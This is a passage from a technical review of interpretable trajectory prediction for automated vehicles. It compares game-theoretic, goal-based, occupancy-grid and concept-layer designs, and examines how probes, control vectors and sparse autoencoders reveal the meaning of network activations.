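| highD (25 merges) | 3.6 m | 2.9 m | 5.0 m | 5.2 m |
| HEE (23 merges) | 3.7 m | 3.2 m | 3.6 m | 3.7 m |

On highD, both versions of TGL did clearly better than the ordinary networks. On HEE, the basic version did about as well as the ordinary networks, but its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was higher than CS-LSTM's (4.7 m against 4.3 m). TGL-D had the lowest error on both datasets, so restricting the desired speed seems to have helped.

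Geiger and Straehle say the small datasets limit the significance of these results. On HEE, TGL-D beats CS-LSTM by 0.4 m, but there would have been no difference if TGL-D's forecast for a single merge had been 10 m worse. Small datasets also favour a predictor with built-in assumptions about driving, since an ordinary network has to learn everything from the examples.

### Clipping the inferred speeds

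The paper comes closest to checking a latent with TGL-DP, a further variant described in an appendix. Before the solver runs, TGL-DP forces each inferred desired speed into a plausible range. The range depends on the cars' latest speeds and on which car the second network predicts will go first.

If TGL-DP predicts that the highway car will go first, it limits the merging driver's desired speed to between 1 and 1.2 times the merging car's current speed, and the highway driver's desired speed to within about 4% of the highway car's current speed. For example, if the merging car is travelling at 22 m/s, its driver's desired speed must be between 22 and 26.4 m/s. If the preference net infers 29 m/s, TGL-DP replaces it with 26.4 m/s.

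Clipping reduced the error at seven seconds from 6.1 m to 5.4 m on highD, and from 5.9 m to 5.6 m on HEE. This is modest evidence that a named variable is useful, because the engineers could see which number to correct and already knew something about which values were sensible.

Clipping is an easy way to guarantee that the value reaching the solver is within the limits for every possible input. It requires no proof about the network, because it overwrites any value outside the limits. But the limits can exclude the correct value, for instance if the merging driver in the example wants to drive at 33 m/s. They also exclude speeds below 22 m/s, which a driver who is braking to fall in behind the highway car may want. The paper doesn't explain the choice of the factors 1.2 and 1.04, so they may suit these 48 merges better than others.

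The limits also depend on which car the second network predicts will go first, so a wrong prediction can cause TGL-DP to apply the wrong check. Suppose the highway car is doing 23 m/s and the preference net infers a desired speed of 20 m/s for the merging driver. If the second network predicts that the highway car will go first, TGL-DP raises the desired speed to 22 m/s. If it predicts that the merging car will go first, the allowed range starts at 19.2 m/s and TGL-DP leaves the desired speed unchanged.

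### Who goes first

Inspecting preferences helps least with the merging order. In the simplified merge, desired speeds of 25 and 23 m/s were compatible with both orders. In the experiments, TGL uses one network, with hidden layers of 16 and 4 neurons, to determine the order and another to determine the time of the merge. Neither network uses the preferences.

Game theorists call the problem of choosing among several equilibria "equilibrium selection". This problem came up again when Geiger and Straehle used the game to plan for an automated car that breaks down beside the on-ramp. They set the car's desired speed to zero, which was possible because the variable had a known meaning. The solver returned two solutions: the car could stop completely and let the other car merge ahead, or keep rolling slowly with the other car behind. The preferences did not determine which to choose.

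One remedy would be to give the weighting net the preferences and the utilities of each solution, which the general design allows. A simpler one would be a fixed rule that an engineer can read and check, such as always choosing the solution with the highest potential. In the example, this rule would predict that the merging car goes first. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for robots, in which the planner selects among equilibria according to an objective that the user specifies. But a planner can impose a rule on its own robot, whereas a predictor has to anticipate what human drivers will do. Geiger and Straehle leave open whether drivers' preferences contain enough information to determine which solution they will choose.

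Recordings show the merging order, so engineers can test whether the order network is well calibrated. For this part of TGL, testing the output gives more direct evidence than inspecting the preferences.

### Energy-based potential games

Strict concavity is a reasonable assumption on a straight highway, but curved lanes can violate it. Diehl, Klosek and colleagues (2023) drop this requirement in *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control*. Their predictor minimises an energy, which is a potential function with its sign reversed. Without concavity, the energy can have many low points, and a solver may stop at a poor one. A neural network therefore proposes a starting point for each mode, and the solver improves it, using only two steps in most of the experiments.

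This makes the method more flexible but weakens the link between the named variables and the forecast. Two steps may not reach a low point, so the forecast may not be an equilibrium of the game that the inferred weights describe. Changing the starting point can also change the forecast, even if those weights stay the same.

The weights also have a different meaning here. TGL infers one set of preferences per driver and uses it for every mode, whereas Diehl and colleagues infer a new set for each mode. In one simulated left turn, the automated car's weight on reaching the speed limit is higher in the mode where it goes first than in the mode where it waits. The weights therefore help explain each outcome, including who goes first. But a driver presumably has only one set of preferences at a time, so the weights are better understood as describing a possible future than as a fact about the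 driver. Another network still assigns each mode's probability.

Diehl and colleagues suggest several uses for the weights. An engineer could remove a term whose weight falls to zero during training. A separate safety module could also brake the car if the scene is dangerous and the weights indicate that the car is about to accelerate. They don't test this module.

They do test accuracy on much larger datasets than the original 48 merges. The first, exiD, contains drone recordings of German motorway entries and exits. Its test set has about 35,000 samples of four vehicles each, from a location absent from the training data. The next table gives the average displacement error over four seconds for the best of five joint modes. The first three predictors in the table use the same network to encode the scene.

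| Predictor | Error on exiD |
|---|---|
| Network without a game layer | 1.07 m |
| The same network with TGL | 1.16 m |
| The same network with the energy-based game | 0.99 m |
| Constant speed | 1.16 m |

Adding TGL made the network worse, and no better on this measure than assuming that every vehicle keeps its speed. A rival team ran the test with a different network from the original, so the result doesn't settle how well TGL works. Many of the vehicles in exiD also move at nearly constant speed, so modelling a game can add little to the predictions. Still, the result suggests that TGL's lead on 25 highD merges may not hold on larger datasets.

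The energy-based game did better, but its advantage depended on the network and the dataset. With a stronger network on exiD, the average error over three training runs was 1.00 m with the game and 1.01 m without it. In eight-second forecasts of city traffic from the Waymo dataset, the game reduced the error from 3.53 m to 3.03 m, much more than the variation between runs. The game did not significantly reduce the number of forecasts in which vehicles overlapped on either dataset.

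The improvement may not come entirely from the game, because Diehl and colleagues also have their network predict where each vehicle is heading. When they removed these predicted goals in a test on exiD, the error rose to 1.10 m, worse than the 1.01 m of the stronger network without a game. Forecasting was also slower with a game, taking 0.116 seconds with theirs and 0.435 seconds with TGL, compared with 0.002 seconds for the network alone.

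### Drivers who care unequally about the gap

Both methods assume that two drivers are equally averse to being close to each other. Diehl and colleagues call this restrictive, and it seems doubtful when a small car merges beside a lorry.

With only two drivers, the assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Suppose the car driver's gap penalty is twice the lorry driver's. Halving every term in the car driver's utility makes the two gap penalties equal without changing how the car driver ranks the paths, so the game has a potential function again. An engineer can therefore interpret a weight only relative to the same driver's other weights. The halving doesn't affect the desired speed, because it is a value inside a term and not a multiplier.

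With three or more drivers, rescaling works only if the unequal penalties follow a suitable pattern. *α-Potential Games for Decentralized Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) proves one such case, in which dividing each vehicle's costs by its own constant makes all the pairs symmetric. Where no exact potential function exists, an approximate one can still yield a solution in which no vehicle can gain more than α by changing only its own plan. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) measures, in an experiment, how much nine vehicles of unequal influence could gain before and after rescaling. Both papers are about controlling automated vehicles, so they do not show that the same costs describe human drivers.

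### Later predictors with a game layer

Work in 2025 and 2026 still combines neural networks with games but divides the tasks between them differently. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) covers intersections without traffic lights. During training, each vehicle in turn improves its plan while the others' plans stay fixed, and a network learns to drive from the resulting trajectories. The network also outputs weights that describe each driver's style. As in TGL, these weights get their meaning from the game, but here the game's solutions are training examples for a network that generates the motion itself.

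Computing time grows with the number of players, so *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (2025) trains a network to choose which road users to include in the game. The training uses derivatives of the equilibrium, much as TGL does. Selecting players adds another decision that the preferences don't explain. If the network leaves out the merging car, that car's inferred desired speed has no effect on the solution, even if it is correct.

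*Trajectory Entropy* (2025) replaces the equilibrium with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a network predicts a vehicle's path in response to the paths from the previous round, so there is no equilibrium condition to verify. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) is closer to TGL. It estimates unknown quantities, such as another driver's target lane or desired speed, during the drive, then solves the game to forecast the other driver's behavior and compute the robot's best response.

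### Whether drivers behave as the game assumes

The accuracy of inferred preferences depends on the game used to infer them. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) measured interactions in recorded traffic and found that sometimes drivers act at the same time, sometimes one responds to the other, and sometimes one leads throughout. A Nash equilibrium in which everyone chooses at once best fits the interactions where drivers act at the same time. If a highway driver commits to a speed early and a merging driver reacts, a predictor that assumes simultaneous choice may infer the wrong preferences.

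Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of the Nash assumption so far in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. They fitted a game with ten parameters per vehicle, including desired speed, to recordings of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. They then changed only how the drivers take account of each other. In one alternative, each driver plans against fixed predictions of the others. In another, all drivers cooperate to minimise their total cost.

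All three versions fitted the recordings almost equally well, with average errors of 1.00 m for the Nash game, 1.03 m for independent planning and 1.05 m for cooperation. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that the assumed game is right, because fitting can adjust the parameters to compensate for a wrong one.

The versions differed more when Khakpour and colleagues predicted the trajectories of vehicles they had not used for fitting, given only each vehicle's route and starting state. For vehicles with another close by, the average error was 7.62 m for the Nash game, 8.09 m for independent planning and 8.04 m for cooperation. The errors were much closer together for the other vehicles. This pattern suggests that drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own aims, but the Nash game's error was only about 6% lower than that of independent planning. The predictions also used average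 parameters for each type of manoeuvre, so they do not show whether a predictor can infer an individual's preferences from a second or two of motion.

Khakpour and colleagues also checked whether their solver had found equilibria. They held the other vehicles' plans fixed and searched for a better plan for each driver in turn. Where the solver had converged, 93 to 94% of drivers could not reduce their cost by more than 1%. Engineers could run the same check on other predictors with a game layer, including those whose solvers stop after a few steps.

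Their model has no separate network for determining which vehicle goes first. The order depends on the parameters and on the solver's starting point, in which every vehicle drives towards its destination at its desired speed, regardless of the others. An error in desired speed could therefore change the predicted order, so checking that variable is more valuable here than in TGL. When they supplied each vehicle's end point, the model reproduced the order in seven of the eight held-out pairs in which one vehicle waited for a gap.

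## Other predictors built around variables with a stated meaning

In TGL, a number means "desired speed" because of its place in an assumed utility function. Other designers have given intermediate variables a meaning by assuming that drivers act rationally to reach a goal, by feeding the variable into a fixed equation of motion, by training it on labelled examples, or by defining it as a comparison between what a driver did and what the driver could have done instead. The choice affects how engineers can check whether a value is right and how much of the forecast depends on that value.

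### Goals inferred from rational driving

A driver who moves into the right-hand lane just before an exit is probably about to leave the highway, because the lane change would otherwise be pointless. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, turn this reasoning into a calculation known as inverse planning. Their system, IGP2, receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and a map. It lists the places each vehicle could be heading for, such as the exits of a roundabout, and assumes that drivers build their routes from a fixed set of manoeuvres, such as following a lane, turning and giving way. For each goal, it then compares two plans:

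1. The best plan from the place where the vehicle first came into view. Its reward, r̂, depends on driving time, smoothness and distance from the car in front.
2. A plan that copies what the vehicle has done since then and continues to the goal in the best way. Its reward is r̄.

If the driver has that goal, the likelihood of the observed motion is e^(r̄ − r̂). Suppose the move to the right falls 0.1 units short of the best plan for exiting and 2 units short of the best plan for staying on the highway. The likelihoods are then 0.90 and 0.14. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the driver intends to exit is now 87%.

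Engineers can inspect these probabilities and the reasoning behind them. For each goal, IGP2 outputs up to two trajectories, which a planner uses to choose the automated vehicle's manoeuvres.

Albrecht and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 100 variations of each of four situations. At a junction where another car was waiting to turn, their vehicle took 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds with a constant-speed forecast and 12.9 seconds when it always gave way. When a car was leaving at an exit, every method took about 6 seconds. In every run, the probability assigned to the true goal rose as evidence accumulated.

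The test conditions were favourable because the simulated drivers chose from the same manoeuvres that IGP2 assumes, and a simulated detector gave 90% probability to the manoeuvre each car was actually performing. The experiments measured driving time, not displacement error, so the loss in forecast accuracy is unknown.

In one test that broke the assumptions, Albrecht and colleagues made a car slow down as if to exit or stop, then accelerate straight ahead. A version of the planner that used only the most probable goal had collisions in 2 to 3% of these runs, while the version that used all the probabilities had none. A requirement on this variable should therefore cover all the probabilities, since the most probable goal can be wrong.

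A driver may also brake for something that the automated vehicle can't see, and IGP2 could wrongly infer that the driver is about to turn. Hawasly and colleagues describe an extension, GOFI, that includes hidden objects among the possible explanations. If a car's braking makes sense only if there is an obstacle behind a parked van, GOFI assigns a higher probability to one being there. They report that GOFI reduced collisions in simulation.

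### Goals without a search for the best plan

*Flash* (Antonello, Dobre and colleagues, 2022), from the same company, Five, also infers goals but uses less computation to update them. For each goal, such as keeping the lane or taking an exit, a small neural network predicts how far the car will travel in each of the next five seconds. A controller then steers a simple model of a car along the corresponding lane.

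At the next observation, Flash compares the car's position with the position that each goal's trajectory predicted. It assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. If the car is exactly where the exit trajectory predicted, and 0.8 m to the side of where the lane-keeping trajectory predicted, the odds of an exit rise by a factor of about 7. Flash also lowers the probability of goals that would need an uncomfortably sharp turn.

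After each update, the predictor redistributes a tenth of the total probability equally among the goals, in case the driver changes plans. With three goals, each goal therefore has a probability of at least 3.3% after every update. This guarantee about a named variable follows from simple arithmetic and holds however the neural networks behave.

Antonello and colleagues tested Flash on NGSIM, a set of recordings from two American highways. After five seconds, Flash's most likely trajectory was off by 2.61 m on average, compared with 2.90 m for the best neural predictor tested against it and 4.99 m for a constant-speed forecast. At two seconds, the neural predictor was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.78 m against Flash's 0.82 m. Flash therefore lost little or no accuracy by being built around goals, compared with methods from 2018 to 2020.

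However, Antonello and colleagues identify speed prediction as the most significant source of the remaining error, most of which did not seem to come from the goals. For cars changing lane, the root mean squared error in distance travelled was 7.1 m after five seconds. At an on-ramp, a correct goal means that the merging car will move into the highway lane, but whether it arrives ahead of the automated vehicle or behind it depends on distances that the neural networks output without explanation.

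Flash also limits acceleration to 6 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 10 m/s³. On about 840,000 samples, the acceleration limit corrected 38 violations and the jerk limit corrected 241,000, with no significant effect on accuracy. The limits ensure that a car could follow the predicted motion, but the driver may still do something else.

### Selfishness as an angle

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, solve a game between drivers, as TGL does, but allow each driver to care how the other fares. They borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which is an angle φ. A driver's utility is

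g₁ = cos(φ) r₁ + sin(φ) r₂,

where r₁ is the driver's own reward and r₂ is the other driver's. An angle of 0° describes an egoistic driver, 45° a prosocial driver who values both rewards equally, and 90° an altruist. At −45°, a competitive driver tries to do better than the other.

Suppose a highway driver can hold speed or let a merging car in, with these invented rewards:

| Choice | Highway driver's reward | Merging driver's reward | Highway driver's utility at 0° | Highway driver's utility at 45° |
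|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Let the car in | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10.6 |

The egoistic driver holds speed and the prosocial driver yields. The two choices are equally good for a driver with tan(φ) = 2/5, or φ of about 22°. Yielding therefore shows only that a driver's angle is above about 22°, and even that depends on the assumed rewards being right.

The system estimates the angle by predicting a trajectory for each of several candidate values and finding the trajectory closest to the driver's actual path. The rewards come from recordings of human driving, through a method that looks for rewards that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice.

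Schwarting and colleagues tested the system on 92 merges from NGSIM and reported squared position error relative to a baseline that predicts each driver separately. Modeling the drivers as egoistic players in a game reduced the error to 0.947 of the baseline. Estimating the angles during each encounter reduced it to 0.753, so most of the gain came from the angles. A 25% reduction in squared error is only about a 13% reduction in root mean squared distance.

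The best fixed angle reached 0.821, and letting the angle vary during a merge works better. That is awkward because in psychology the angle describes a person. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the drivers they merged with, although the same people presumably play both roles on different days. The angle may be a better description of how a driver handles one encounter than of the driver's character.

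The angle's meaning also depends on the theory behind the game. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* points out that game-theoretic models treat people as rational and utility-maximising. If a driver instead follows a simple habit, such as always braking for a car on a ramp, the software will still find a best-fitting angle, but that angle won't measure the driver's concern for others.

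### Latents that feed a fixed equation

Neumeier and colleagues , whose latents feed equations of motion, make no assumptions about what drivers want. Besides the acceleration, they use two latents, λ and μ, which describe an S-shaped sideways movement over a five-second forecast:

y(t) = λ[S(μ(t − 2.5)) − S(−2.5μ)], with S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

λ sets the size and direction of the movement, and μ sets how abrupt it is. With λ = 4 and μ = 2, the car moves 3.9 m sideways, about the width of a lane. With the same λ and μ = 0.5, it moves only 2.2 m, so λ is not quite the sideways distance.

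The paper proposes checking the latents against physical rules, such as requiring λ to lie between −8 and 8. This limit is based on values fitted to real trajectories, which mostly fell between −7.5 and 7.5. S is always between 0 and 1, so the predicted sideways movement can never exceed the size of λ, and a forecast that obeys the rule puts the car less than 8 m to the side. The rule only weakly satisfies the fourth condition, that meeting the requirement limits the output error, because a forecast that wrongly puts a car 4 m to the side, in the automated vehicle's lane, still passes.

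Neumeier and colleagues report no test of the rule. They do not say how many forecasts broke it or what share of those were wrong.

They did test accuracy on highD, using about 130,000 samples, a third of them for testing. The sideways error was at most about 2.85 m in 95% of forecasts, for both their network and an ordinary one with seven times as many parameters. They left forward motion out of the comparison because they consider it easier to predict. The omission matters because their decoder assumes constant acceleration for five seconds, so it cannot represent a merging driver who speeds up for two seconds and then holds a steady speed.

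In their most informative experiment, Neumeier and colleagues compared two versions of the network, one of which had an additional training term that keeps the latents close to an expected distribution. For each recording, they fitted λ to the path the car went on to take, then compared this with the λ each version had inferred beforehand. The two versions had similar trajectory errors, so measuring those errors alone would not have shown that the version without the additional term inferred λ less accurately and with a bias. When they used the latents to classify manoeuvres, that version recognised 58% of the cars that kept their lane, compared with 79% for the other.

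### Occupancy of the road

*Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) describes P3, a system that uses a variable found in the training data, unlike the angle and λ. P3 receives laser scans, a map and the intended route. It divides the ground into squares 0.4 m wide and predicts the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will be in each square, at half-second intervals up to five seconds ahead. Separate layers distinguish parked cars from oncoming ones and include road users that may be hidden from view. The recorded positions of road users supply the labels, so engineers can check whether the probabilities are well calibrated.

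P3's final output is a path for the automated vehicle. For each candidate path, the planner finds the highest occupancy probability among the squares the vehicle would cover and adds a penalty proportional to it. A second penalty multiplies the probability by the vehicle's speed, so a 10% chance of an obstacle adds twice as much at 20 m/s as at 10 m/s. Other penalties cover comfort, progress and traffic rules.

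Other road users affect the plan only through this grid. In NMP, an earlier system, the network detected other cars but calculated the planning costs separately, so a detected car could have no effect on the plan. Paths from NMP hit another road user within five seconds in 5.2% of recorded test cases, compared with 1.8% for P3. Sadat and colleagues think the consistent use of predictions may explain the difference, but the systems differ in other ways too.

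A more controlled comparison varied only what the planner received and whether the whole system learned together. The table gives collisions within five seconds.

| What the planner received | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted trajectories | 2.94% | 2.21% |
| Occupancy grid | 1.96% | 1.78% |

The grid helped in both cases in these open-loop tests. Sadat and colleagues also ran 80 closed-loop simulations in which initially hidden vehicles failed to give way. The jointly trained system with the grid collided in 9.8% of them, compared with 18.5% for the version with predicted trajectories.

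The grid does not distinguish one car from another. It can show a 20% chance that some vehicle will be beside the automated vehicle after three seconds, but not whether the merging car will go first or second. An engineer needs a different variable to check the merging order.

### Labelled situations in an existing network

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) attach labels to a network that has already learned to drive. They use a planner from the company Motional that scores 146 candidate paths for its own vehicle and chooses the best, so their results apply to trajectory predictors only by analogy.

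CW-Net replaces the planner's final scoring layer with two new layers. The first, a concept layer, estimates the probability of labelled situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second ranks the candidate paths using only these estimates. The rest of the network stays fixed, and the new layers learn to reproduce the original planner's choices.

Driving performance hardly changed in simulations on nuPlan, a large planning benchmark, where no measure differed from the original planner's by more than about 1.3%. Averaged over the concepts, however, accuracy on held-out data was only 54%, with 77% recall and 23% precision. For "approaching stopped vehicle", precision was 20%, so four out of five detections were false. A network can therefore rank paths well using concept values that are often wrong, probably because those values also carry information that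 their names do not describe.

Kenny and colleagues then ran the system in a real car on closed sites, with a safety driver. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the display showed a high probability of "approaching stopped vehicle". When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with a similar reading. There was no stopped vehicle, so the concept value was false, but it helped locate the fault because the scoring layer depended on it.

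In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a pick-up zone. The display suggested that parked cars were the reason, and the car moved off after the driver repositioned it further from them. This test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the original planner drove and the concept layer ran beside it, so the concept layer's readings did not influence the car's decisions.

The test with a cyclist gives the best support for inspecting intermediate variables. The car stopped safely every time, so a behavioural test would have found no fault. But the "close to cyclist" probability stayed below 1%, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car. The low reading pointed to a real fault, but it was weak evidence on its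 own because this concept had a precision of about zero on held-out data.

Kenny and colleagues showed videos of these three events to 120 people online to see whether the explanations would change other people's minds. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, and the other saw a general statement that the car had learned from human drivers. Participants rated their agreement with the driver's initial, mistaken account from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them.

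A fourth event, which the paper leaves out of its results, shows why this is not evidence that the explanations are correct. The car had braked for no visible reason, and CW-Net again indicated a stopped vehicle. The actual cause was a failure in the part of the planner that generates candidate paths. That part runs before the concept layer, which cannot reveal that all the candidate paths it receives are bad. Participants who saw the wrong explanation still rejected the driver's account significantly more often than the control group did, so an explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

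### Responsibility as a counterfactual

*Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility* (Hsu, Leung and colleagues, 2023) defines responsibility as how far a driver takes the welfare of others into account. It measures this counterfactually, by comparing what happened with what could have happened. For example, if a highway driver slows down and another car merges comfortably, one could compare how the merging driver fared with how they would have fared if the highway driver had held speed. If slowing down helped the merging driver a lot, that would suggest the highway driver was highly responsible.

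Their method groups the measured values into levels and builds those levels into an existing trajectory predictor. The predictor still takes past motion as input and outputs a set of trajectories, but an engineer can also inspect the inferred level. They report that its forecasts on nuScenes, a public traffic dataset, were interpretable and accurate. They also propose using the measure to analyse recorded traffic.

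Responsibility level has a practical advantage over desired speed because engineers can calculate it after an encounter and compare it with the level the predictor inferred in advance. But agreement would show only that the predictor had learned the definition. That definition depends on which alternative actions people choose to consider and how they measure welfare, and different choices could change whether the same driver is classified as responsible.

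### Company arguments about structured interfaces

Several of these systems come from companies, whose engineers disagree about how much structure to build in. Their arguments also promote their own designs. Antonello and colleagues at Five argue that engineers can't improve one part of an entangled learned system in isolation, but can replace or retrain a single part of Flash. Hawasly and colleagues say Five aims to build prediction modules that design and testing teams can interpret and verify against stated requirements.

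Sadat and colleagues object to the usual interface between detector and planner, a list of objects that leaves out anything below a confidence threshold. If a real pedestrian scores just below the threshold, the planner receives no warning. Companies add a separate fail-safe system to catch such mistakes, but then have to decide which system to trust when the two disagree.

This is a strong argument against passing on only a list of detected objects, but a weaker one against named variables in general, because P3's grid also has a stated meaning and preserves uncertain detections as low probabilities. However, the grid has many more values to inspect. Neumeier and colleagues summarise a forecast in three numbers, which an engineer can read quickly. A grid covering 140 by 80 m, with 0.4 m squares and 11 time steps, has 770,000 probabilities for each type of road user. That is too many for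 a person to read, so engineers would have to express their requirements as rules that software can check.

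## Finding meaning in the internal activations of large predictors

Most of the strongest trajectory predictors have no explicit variable, such as a goal probability or desired speed, that an engineer can read. They are transformers, neural networks that represent each element of a scene, such as a car or a stretch of lane, as a list of numbers and repeatedly update each list using the others. These lists are the network's hidden states, and the numbers in them are its activations. A hidden state might have 128 activations, and designers don't assign a meaning to any of them, so engineers who want a named variable have to look for one after training.

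### Reading a feature with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read a chosen feature, such as a car's speed class, from a hidden state h. It computes a score for each class c and picks the class with the highest score:

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

Engineers fit the weights w_c and b_c to labelled examples without changing the predictor, then measure the probe's accuracy on new examples. They keep the probe simple because a large network might work out the speed from information scattered across the activations. A linear probe succeeds only if flat boundaries already separate the classes.

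In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) probed Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, three transformers that each forecast six trajectories per road user. They sorted motion into four speed classes (high, moderate, low and backwards), three acceleration classes (accelerating, decelerating and constant) and four direction classes (left, right, straight and stationary). They also probed for the type of road user.

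For RedMotion on the Waymo dataset, the speed probe was right 94.5% of the time, the direction probe about 80%, and the probe for road-user type almost always. On Argoverse 2, with the same length of past motion, the speed probe was right only 75.3% of the time. These figures need a baseline because the classes are uneven. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting*, Wagner's 2025 doctoral thesis, reports that 62% of the Waymo examples and 53% of the Argoverse 2 examples fall in the low-speed class, so a probe could reach those accuracies by always answering "low", without using the activations.

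The classes are also too coarse for a highway merge. "High" covers every speed above 50 km/h (about 14 m/s), so cars merging at 23 and 27 m/s are in the same class. A probe for desired speed would be more useful, but recordings don't include labels for it.

### Untrained networks pass the same test

High probe accuracy may show little about what a network has learned. In *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?*, Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2026) studied networks that predict the automated vehicle's own motion in a simulator. An encoder compresses half a second of 22 recorded signals into 64 numbers. A second network predicts those numbers up to a second ahead, given the steering, accelerator and brake commands. The researchers trained 90 versions, covering six vehicles, five training set-ups and three random starting points.

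They then fitted small networks, which work like nonlinear probes, to recover the vehicle's position, heading, speed and turning rate from the 64 numbers. The networks typically explained about 97% of the variation. With untrained encoders, whose weights were still random, they explained 98 to 99%, and the untrained encoder did better in 89 of 90 comparisons. The quantities were already among the input signals, and random mixing had not destroyed them.

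The same explanation could account for much of the speed probe's success in *Words in Motion*, because those predictors also receive past speed as an input. Wagner and Taş found that the speed probe's accuracy rose during training, but the probes were learning at the same time, so the rise doesn't show how much the predictor contributed. Comparing the result with an untrained predictor would help separate the predictor's contribution from the probes'.

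Spotorno and colleagues also tested whether the predictions change correctly when a command changes slightly. Accurate forecasts do not guarantee this. For example, suppose the forecast error for a command x is sin(n²x)/n. This error is never larger than 1/n, but its slope at x = 0 is n. With n = 100, the forecast is always within 0.01 of the truth, but its rate of change at x = 0 is off by 100.

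Something similar happened in the experiments. One second ahead, the networks' responses to small changes in future commands were a third to a half as large as the simulated vehicle's responses and matched them poorly in direction. When the networks were used to choose among five to seven similar commands, the results were worse on average than keeping the original command in all 12 comparisons.

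Spotorno and colleagues warn that such measurements "must not be interpreted as safety or controller-performance certificates". Their study covers one simulated route and one automated driver, and does not involve predicting other road users. But a trajectory predictor could have the same fault if its hidden states contain a car's speed while its forecasts respond wrongly to it.

### Changing an activation to see whether it matters

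A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the output depends on it. The later layers may not use it, just as TGL's order network does not use the inferred desired speeds.

Engineers can test whether a forecast depends on a feature by changing the activations and running the rest of the network. If the forecast were a weighted sum of the hidden state h, y = u · h, adding τv to h would change the forecast by τ(u · v). This change is zero when v is at right angles to u, even if a probe can read a feature along v. Real predictors are more complicated, so engineers have to measure the effect.

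A control vector is a direction chosen for this purpose. The simplest kind is the difference between the average hidden states of two classes:

v = mean(h for fast cars) − mean(h for slow cars)

h′ = h + τv

The number τ sets the strength of the change, and a negative value pushes towards the slow class. Taş and Wagner use a variant in which they pair examples from the two classes and subtract one hidden state from the other in each pair. They then take the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. They compute it at the last observed time step and add it to the hidden states for every past time step.

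On Waymo, the speed vector could change RedMotion's forecast speed by −50% to +50%, almost in proportion to τ (correlation 0.988). This is much better evidence than the probe provided that the forecast depends on something related to speed.

The vectors also had effects that their names do not suggest. In one example, raising the speed of a car that was about to turn right also changed its route. Wagner describes another example, in which pushing a left-turning car towards "left" made it accelerate, and a strong push towards "right" made it stationary. Wagner suggests that the push towards "right" cancelled the left turn in the car's encoded past, so the car appeared not to have moved.

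The vectors for different features are also hard to tell apart. The acceleration vector was only 6.8° from the vector from pedestrian to vehicle, and 11.5° from the speed vector. Two random directions in a 128-dimensional space are usually within about 10° of a right angle. Taş and Wagner expected this similarity, because accelerating, driving fast and being a vehicle all go with faster motion. The similarity makes it unclear to a verifier which of the three features caused a change in the forecast.

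Strong pushes are harder still to interpret, because they can produce activations that never occur in traffic. With τ at −200, RedMotion's forecasts for pedestrians became more winding than a U-turn. This shows how the network responds to unusual activations, but is little evidence of how it makes ordinary forecasts.

Control vectors can still be useful. Taş and Wagner simulated slower traffic by stretching the first half of each recorded future over the full eight seconds. On these recordings, RedMotion's average displacement error for the best of its six trajectories was 3.27 m. Applying a speed vector with τ = −50 reduced the error to 1.17 m without retraining. However, Taş and Wagner knew how much slower the traffic was, which engineers in a new city would have to estimate.

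### Sparse autoencoders

Nearly parallel control vectors could mean that the same activations carry several features at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such features by rewriting the hidden state as a code s in which most entries are zero, then reconstructing the hidden state from that code:

s = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d s + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the weights W and offsets b to minimise

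‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖s‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the entries in s, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If this works well, each entry corresponds to one feature, which an engineer can identify by looking at the scenes where the entry is large.

Taş and Wagner computed control vectors from the autoencoder's sparse codes and converted them back into ordinary activations. Of the code lengths they tried, from 16 to 512 entries, 128 worked best. The correlation between τ and the change in speed rose from 0.988 to 0.993, and τ roughly matched the percentage change, so a τ of −50 cut the speed by about half.

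They take the improved control as a sign that the sparse codes capture more distinct features, but the angles between the vectors do not support this. The speed and acceleration vectors moved closer together, from 11.5° to 9.5° apart, and the angle between the acceleration and road-user vectors stayed at about 7°.

The speed vector also depended heavily on the examples used to fit it. Comparing speeds below 25 km/h with speeds above 50 km/h gave the correlation of 0.993, but comparing speeds of 25–50 km/h with speeds above 50 km/h gave only 0.355. On Argoverse 2, a vector fitted without an autoencoder could not reduce the forecast speed by more than 3%. The method therefore worked best for telling slow traffic from faster traffic, and there is little evidence that it can distinguish the speeds that matter in a highway merge.

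### Removing other road users

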